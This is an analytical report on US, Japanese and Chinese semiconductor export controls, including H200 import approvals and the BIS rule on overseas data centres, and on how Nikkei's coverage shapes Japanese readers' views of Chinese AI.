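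Beijing did ration H200s. Before the end of January it let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 in total, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*. IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips*, which summarized the Nikkei Asia story, had reported that the first approvals were expected at the end of the month.

Few chips arrived after the January approval. In July Chinese officials again told companies, this time including DeepSeek, that they would be allowed to buy some. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, less than half the January figure (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each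 by August 19. Together, that was about 5 percent of the number Beijing had approved in January.

Beijing's caution explains only part of the shortfall, because Washington also set conditions. Chinese buyers had to show they had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes, and Nvidia had to certify it had enough stock in the United States. Business Standard (2026) put the American limit at 75,000 chips per approved customer. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put it at up to 100,000 and said most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. According to MERICS, the Mercator Institute for China Studies, extra security reviews reportedly delayed some exports too.

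Nikkei Asia was therefore right that Beijing would neither ban the H200 nor let companies buy it freely. But the later reports describe permissions that officials gave company by company and kept revising. That is looser than the rules on total volume that Nikkei Asia's sources expected, unless Beijing has a cap it has not made public.

### Japan's controls and Japanese companies

Japan makes many of the machines that Chinese chip factories need. In March 2023 its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry announced licensing rules for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines that clean wafers, deposit and etch layers, and print circuits. The rules took effect that July. They do not name China, but they give exporters a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions that do not include it. In early 2025 the ministry proposed controls on more than ten further semiconductor-related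 items and added Chinese organisations to its list of buyers that exporters should treat with caution.

China objected each time, but it is hard to say which of its actions were retaliation. In July 2023 it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Many observers saw this as a response to the American, Dutch and Japanese controls, although the licensing applied to every country. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it tightened its equipment rules further, and that Toyota feared for its supply of critical minerals. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to military users in Japan. The ban arose from a dispute over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, so it shouldn't count as a response to the chip rules.

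It is harder to establish how Nikkei's reporters in Beijing and Tokyo differed in covering these rules. The companies with the most at stake are equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron, which earned more than 40 percent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024. Those sales continued because the Japanese rules cover advanced equipment, and Chinese factories were also buying many machines for older kinds of chips.

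Nikkei Asia's coverage of DeepSeek set out Japanese companies' interests. *As DeepSeek inspires AI underdogs, Japan software stocks surge*, from February 2025, compared share prices on January 24 and February 5. Shares in the cable maker Fujikura fell 14 percent, and those in the chip-testing equipment maker Advantest fell 16 percent. NEC's shares rose 17 percent and Nomura Research Institute's rose 15 percent, because investors expected cheap models to spread the use of AI services. Preferred Networks, a leading Japanese AI startup, also saw an opportunity. Its chief executive researcher, Daisuke Okanohara, said that talented engineers with few chips could imitate DeepSeek in six months to a year.

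The sources were mostly fund managers and others with a professional interest in these shares, and the comparison covered less than two weeks. The article also attributed the rise in software shares to strong company results, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to DeepSeek. Its warning that competition was moving away from AI chips looks wrong in hindsight. A year later, three Chinese companies had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s, and DeepSeek was reportedly seeking outside investors so it could buy more computing power.

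### The American rule on overseas data centres

Nikkei Asia reported in February 2025 that Singapore accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's sales from February to October 2024, ahead of China's 13 percent. The article didn't explain why such a small country bought so much. Nvidia assigned sales by the customer's billing address, so the figure doesn't show where the chips went. Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

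On November 16, 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict this remote access. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman who had introduced a bill for the same purpose, had argued that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The new rule looks at who uses the chips as well as where they are. According to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, it has these main parts:

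- An overseas data centre needs an American licence for its chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Power supplied through intermediaries counts too.
- Sales of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
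- Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt under certain conditions.

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. About 760 H200s would reach the limit, and the 10,000 that ByteDance received in August would total about 13 times the limit.

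The rule could matter more to Chinese companies than the H200 deliveries did, since most of the chips they can buy under American licences must stay abroad. It could also hurt the countries that host those chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected it to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations criticised how the rule was drafted, saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

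China proposed its own export controls on AI technology in October 2026, a month before the American rule.

### Do the controls work?

Nikkei Asia's coverage suggests that American export controls made Chinese companies more inventive but also held China back. Its February 2025 article described DeepSeek's low-cost model as "an ingenuity born out of US sanctions". A year later, its report on the plan for 100,000 wafers questioned whether China could reach that target without the best foreign machines.

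Nikkei Asia gave no source for the line about ingenuity, and the same article contains a reason to doubt it. Japanese developers were also short of advanced chips, because they lacked money, yet the article pointed out that Japan had not produced a DeepSeek. Scarcity may have encouraged DeepSeek to use chips efficiently, but the company also needed the engineers and a large number of chips to begin with. It trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had made by reducing the capabilities of a better chip to comply with the first American rules.

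McGuire argues that the controls are working. After R1 caused alarm that China was catching up, DeepSeek took fifteen months to release a model with a new architecture, and McGuire thinks that model did not close the gap. Wendy Chang of MERICS called China's decision to let its large technology companies buy H200s "a reality check for its AI chip ambitions". This is strong evidence, because Beijing allowed the imports even though it had good reason to prefer Chinese chips. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that a chip shortage will constrain it until Huawei makes more Ascend 950 chips. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble* attributes that shortage to American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

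The argument that export controls speed up China's self-reliance rests mainly on what Chinese companies have done since the controls were imposed. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, and SMIC's shares rose 10 percent in Hong Kong after V4's release. Trivium China argues that DeepSeek's published research shows other Chinese laboratories how to work with less computing power and replace Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company stood to gain from more sales to China, opposed the restrictions, arguing that they handed the Chinese market to Huawei.

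The two cases are compatible, and Trivium China accepts both. In its view, a shortage of chips forced DeepSeek to get more out of each one and also limits the company's progress. The controls could slow Chinese AI for several years and still give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had.

When Washington relaxed its rules on the H200, Beijing restricted purchases to protect its own chip industry, which complicates the argument that selling more American chips would keep China dependent on them. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, quoted analysts who saw the July permissions as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remained the goal. Some of the move to Huawei is therefore due to Chinese policy, and that part would probably have continued under looser American controls. The controls may have persuaded Beijing to adopt that policy, but a single relaxation,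 with conditions on both sides, is too little evidence to judge how much they mattered.

V5 should provide better evidence. If DeepSeek trains it from the start on Huawei's Ascend chips and it performs close to the best American models, the claim that China still needs Nvidia for training will be much weaker. If DeepSeek uses the Ascend chips only to refine or run the model, China will have made little progress on training since June.

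## What Japanese readers learn from Nikkei about Chinese AI

Nikkei can influence what its Japanese subscribers think of Chinese AI, and it can influence other Japanese readers through analysts and newsrooms that use its stories. Subscriber numbers and citations are fairly easy to find, but they don't show whether the reporting changed anyone's views.

### Who reads Nikkei

Nikkei's audited print circulation was 1,173,206 in June 2026, down 8.9 percent in a year, according to *新聞発行部数ランキング2026* (2026) on the advertising trade blog 広告代理店の未来を考えるブログ. It ranked third among the national papers, behind the *Yomiuri* with just under 5 million and the *Asahi* with 3.06 million. Nikkei told advertisers in its *Media Data* (2017) that it printed more than 2.7 million copies, so print circulation has fallen by more than half in nine years.

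Nikkei has replaced many of those readers online. It has 1.21 million digital subscribers, including subscribers to affiliated titles such as Nikkei Prime, according to Reuters Institute's *Japan* (2026), a country profile from a journalism research centre at Oxford University. The *Asahi* has about 300,000. The main Nikkei website alone passed a million subscribers in December 2024, according to Nikkei Asia's *Japanese Nikkei Online Edition reaches 1 million paid subscribers*.

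Some people subscribe to both the print and digital editions, but even counting them twice, the total is only about 2 percent of Japan's population. Not every subscriber chooses the paper personally. Nikkei attributed its recent online growth largely to companies, which use the site for staff training, and to schools and universities.

Nikkei's readers have unusual influence at work, though. In August 2024 Nikkei surveyed 1,849 readers of its online edition. Among those with jobs, 64 percent were managers and 53 percent worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to Nikkei Research's *BtoB Research in Japan* (2025). The figures for people without a Nikkei account were 28 and 27 percent. Nikkei readers were also about three times as likely to have a say in new business at their companies. Nikkei Research has an incentive to make these readers look important, because the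 brochure sells access to them, but the gap is wide and unsurprising for a business daily.

It is unclear how many Japanese readers saw the chip exclusives. Nikkei Asia published the stories on Huawei's engineers, the wafer plan and the H200 in English, and readers of the Japanese daily would have seen them only if Nikkei also ran them there. Reuters's credit to "the Japanese newspaper" for the wafer story loosely describes Nikkei and is not evidence that the story ran in Japanese. The translation that Nikkei describes publicly is mostly from Japanese into English.

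### Who cites it

NLI Research Institute, the think tank of the Nippon Life insurance group, published *中国視点で考える「DeepSeek」ショック* (三浦 [Miura], 2025), a note on DeepSeek, in February 2025, a month after the R1 model alarmed American markets. The note shows how a Japanese analyst used Nikkei, citing the newspaper in two of its 21 footnotes.

The first cites Nikkei's story of January 29 for the allegation that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's data against its terms. The same footnote cites 36Kr Japan, the Japanese site of Nikkei's Chinese partner, for the claim that DeepSeek's total costs, including chips and operations, might run to billions of dollars. Because these are separate claims, neither source confirms the other. Nikkei Asia's English explainer credited Bloomberg with the news of the investigation. If the Japanese story did too, Miura was citing Nikkei for Bloomberg's reporting.

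The second footnote cites a Nikkei data feature from March 2024, which counted 5,381 data centres in the United States and 449 in China. Miura used the numbers to argue that China still had good reason to build more. The count includes data centres of any size, so the gap in computing power could be much larger or smaller than twelvefold.

On Huawei's chips, Miura relied on Tom's Hardware instead of Nikkei, citing a report that Huawei's Ascend chip ran DeepSeek's models at 60 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Nikkei Asia had published its exclusive on Huawei's engineers only two months earlier. Miura's main argument about export controls is that they may only delay China's progress, because they also push China to do more research of its own. Miura cites no newspaper for this argument. Nikkei provided an allegation and a statistic for the note, but there is little sign that it shaped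 the conclusions.

A ministry paper or a speech in Japan's parliament that relied on a Nikkei exclusive would be better evidence of influence on policy. But the trade ministry needs press reports less than most readers do, because it issues the export licences and so deals directly with the companies that sell machines to Chinese factories.

Nikkei's stories also reach readers through Reuters, which summarised both the wafer story and the H200 story on the day they appeared or soon after. News outlets in other countries ran its accounts. Reuters also publishes in Japanese, so an English exclusive can reach Japanese readers even if the Japanese daily doesn't print it. But these readers get only a summary. Reuters opened its account of the wafer plan with the companies' expansion and the two targets, and a reader who stopped there would not know that an executive at one of SMIC's suppliers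 doubted the targets.

### Whether it changes minds

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 online survey, 41 percent of Japanese respondents trusted the news overall, against an average of 37 percent across the 48 markets it covers. The figure covers news of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people believe what they read about China or AI. The institute's profile of Japan describes newspapers as losing influence as their readers age and voters increasingly turn to online video.

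Polls about China have a similar limitation. Genron NPO, a Tokyo think tank, surveys Japanese opinion of China, but a poll on where people learn about the country could isolate Nikkei's influence only if it included questions about individual newspapers. It would also need separate questions about AI, because someone's view of Chinese chips may have little to do with their view of the Chinese government. Academic work on the press is often about journalists rather than readers, as Lu's thesis is.

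Comparing Nikkei's readers with everyone else wouldn't be enough to show what they learn from the paper. Many of them manage parts of large companies, and some will know about Chinese competitors from their work. If they were more worried about Huawei than other people, their jobs might be the reason. Nikkei Research tells clients to be careful about using its panel of Nikkei account holders for studies of media and information sources.

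The same brochure describes a survey in which the company asked people how they had changed the way they gathered business information since Covid-19. Thirty of 1,916 Nikkei account holders (1.6%) mentioned AI, as did 4 of 579 other people (0.7%). The brochure presents this as a sign that Nikkei's panel gives richer answers, but with only four mentions in the second group, the difference could easily be chance.

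An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give one group a Nikkei story about the wafer plan and another group an unrelated story, then ask both how soon they expect China to make all its own AI chips. They would need to ask again some weeks later, since people forget most of what they read.

The swings in Japanese share prices after R1 show that some investors revised their views. But those investors were hearing about DeepSeek from every news organisation at once, so the swings don't show what effect Nikkei's coverage had.

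News reports may have mattered more in Japan than elsewhere because most Japanese readers could not check a story about DeepSeek against their own experience of generative AI. In a 2024 government survey that Miura cites, 9.1 percent of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 46.3 percent of Americans and 56.3 percent of Chinese. This inexperience may have made Japanese readers easier to persuade, or they may just have been less interested. The figures are two years old, and Japanese use of chatbots has grown since.

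### What other Japanese-language sources offer

Besides Nikkei, Japanese readers can get news of Chinese AI from Toyo Keizai, a business publisher that runs translations of articles from Bloomberg and the Chinese business magazine Caixin. In June 2026 it carried Caixin's *ファーウェイ開発の半導体が「世界最先端」に躍り出る？* (2026), on Huawei's plan to match 1.4 nm chips by 2031. The article describes what Huawei calls its "tau law", the theory behind the plan, and "logic folding", a design technique meant to carry signals more efficiently. The headline's suggestion that Huawei's chips could become the world's most advanced is generous, given how Huawei counts its transistors.

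In September Toyo Keizai carried Bloomberg's *中国DeepSeek､ファーウェイ製AI半導体を16万個導入へ* (2026), which reported that DeepSeek planned to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips into a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. That is a huge order given how scarce Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is. Like Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources. Toyo Keizai reserves most of the article for paying members and labels the summary as written by AI.

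Almost two years after Nikkei Asia's first Huawei exclusive, the monthly business magazine FACTA published an article on much the same subject. *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」* (2026) describes how Huawei is using subsidiaries and affiliates to bring the whole chip supply chain inside China. Its emphasis is more political than that of Nikkei Asia's story, which was mainly about engineers and the companies they helped. FACTA's headline refers to a national strategy to make 70 percent of chips at home by 2028, and its opening sentences mention that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, once served in the Chinese military.

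*Gaiko* (外交), a foreign-policy journal that Japan's foreign ministry carries on its website, offers the sharpest contrast with Nikkei. Tomoo Marukawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, spent three months in Shenzhen from June 2025 and then moved to Beijing. His article *技術大国中国のAI最前線* (Marukawa 2025) described how AI was used in everyday life. In Shenzhen, face recognition opened the doors of both new office towers and flats in the slums. The AI company iFLYTEK said that 50,000 schools used its system for marking handwritten exams and 76,000 medical institutions used its system for advising doctors.

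Marukawa was not easily impressed. The face-recognition lock on an old Beijing block of flats had no power, and the door stood open. Driverless buses ran every day in Shenzhen almost empty, because an ordinary bus ride cost about 2 yuan and China had plenty of drivers. UBTech, then the only listed Chinese company specialising in humanoid and four-legged robots, lost 1.1 billion yuan in 2024 on sales of 1.3 billion.

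Marukawa and Nikkei Asia gave readers quite different impressions of whether American chip controls hold back Chinese AI. Nikkei Asia's wafer story, published a few months later, treated the lack of factory capacity and foreign machines as a serious obstacle. Marukawa thought the controls had apparently stopped China's progress in supercomputers but saw no sign that they were slowing its AI. Companies were still using Nvidia chips they had imported before the ban, and new A100s and H100s were openly on sale in Shenzhen. Huawei had also linked 384 of its own chips into a system that it said had 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's. Marukawa concluded that the United States should give up trying to keep chips from China and compete by finding better uses for AI.

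Much of the disagreement arises because Marukawa looked at everyday uses of AI and Nikkei Asia looked at the leading laboratories. Marking exams and recognising faces take far less computing power than training a leading model, so someone living in Shenzhen might not notice a shortage of advanced chips that was severe for DeepSeek. The Huawei comparison is also weaker than it sounds. If Huawei was comparing its system with Nvidia's 72-chip one, as SemiAnalysis did, each Huawei chip did about a third as much work as an Nvidia chip. Marukawa's account is better evidence of how widely Chinese people use AI, because he was there and describes the failures too. Nikkei Asia's reporting is the better guide to the limits facing the leading laboratories, and DeepSeek has since acknowledged that it is short of chips.

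Someone who reads only Nikkei's chip stories could learn a lot about SMIC's factories but very little about how Chinese schools and hospitals use AI.

### Competition and safety

A business daily might be expected to treat Chinese AI as a matter of competition and supply chains and pay little attention to whether the systems are safe, and the articles give this objection some support. Nikkei Asia's chip exclusives are about suppliers, factory capacity and trade. Its explainer on distillation covers whether DeepSeek had taken a competitor's data. Nikkei's feature on data centres ran in a series on economic security, under a headline predicting an American monopoly.

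But a story about a chip factory would contain little about safety in any newspaper. A fair test would count how many of Nikkei's articles on Chinese AI in a year were about accidents, misuse or regulation, and do the same for a general paper such as the *Asahi*. Nikkei does investigate some harms from technology. In a study of election-related videos, it found that anonymous creators accounted for 55 percent of the views, according to the Reuters Institute, but that study was about Japanese politics rather than Chinese AI.

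Other Japanese accounts share much of the same emphasis. Marukawa describes face recognition at the gates of housing estates without discussing surveillance. FACTA introduces AI as something that decides a country's military power and industrial competitiveness. Miura's note covers the widest range of topics, including job losses, false information, DeepSeek's refusal to answer some political questions and the risk that users' data will leak to China. Miura suggests that Japanese companies reduce that risk by using DeepSeek's published code or running its models on American cloud services. Miura also explains that China had regulated generative AI step by step since 2022 but had no comprehensive AI law, and that Chinese policy leaned towards promoting the technology.

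Even Miura's note does not discuss the risk that people could lose control of a very capable model or use one to attack computer networks. Nikkei's business focus may therefore explain less than the objection implies, since an academic and an insurer's economist left out the same dangers.
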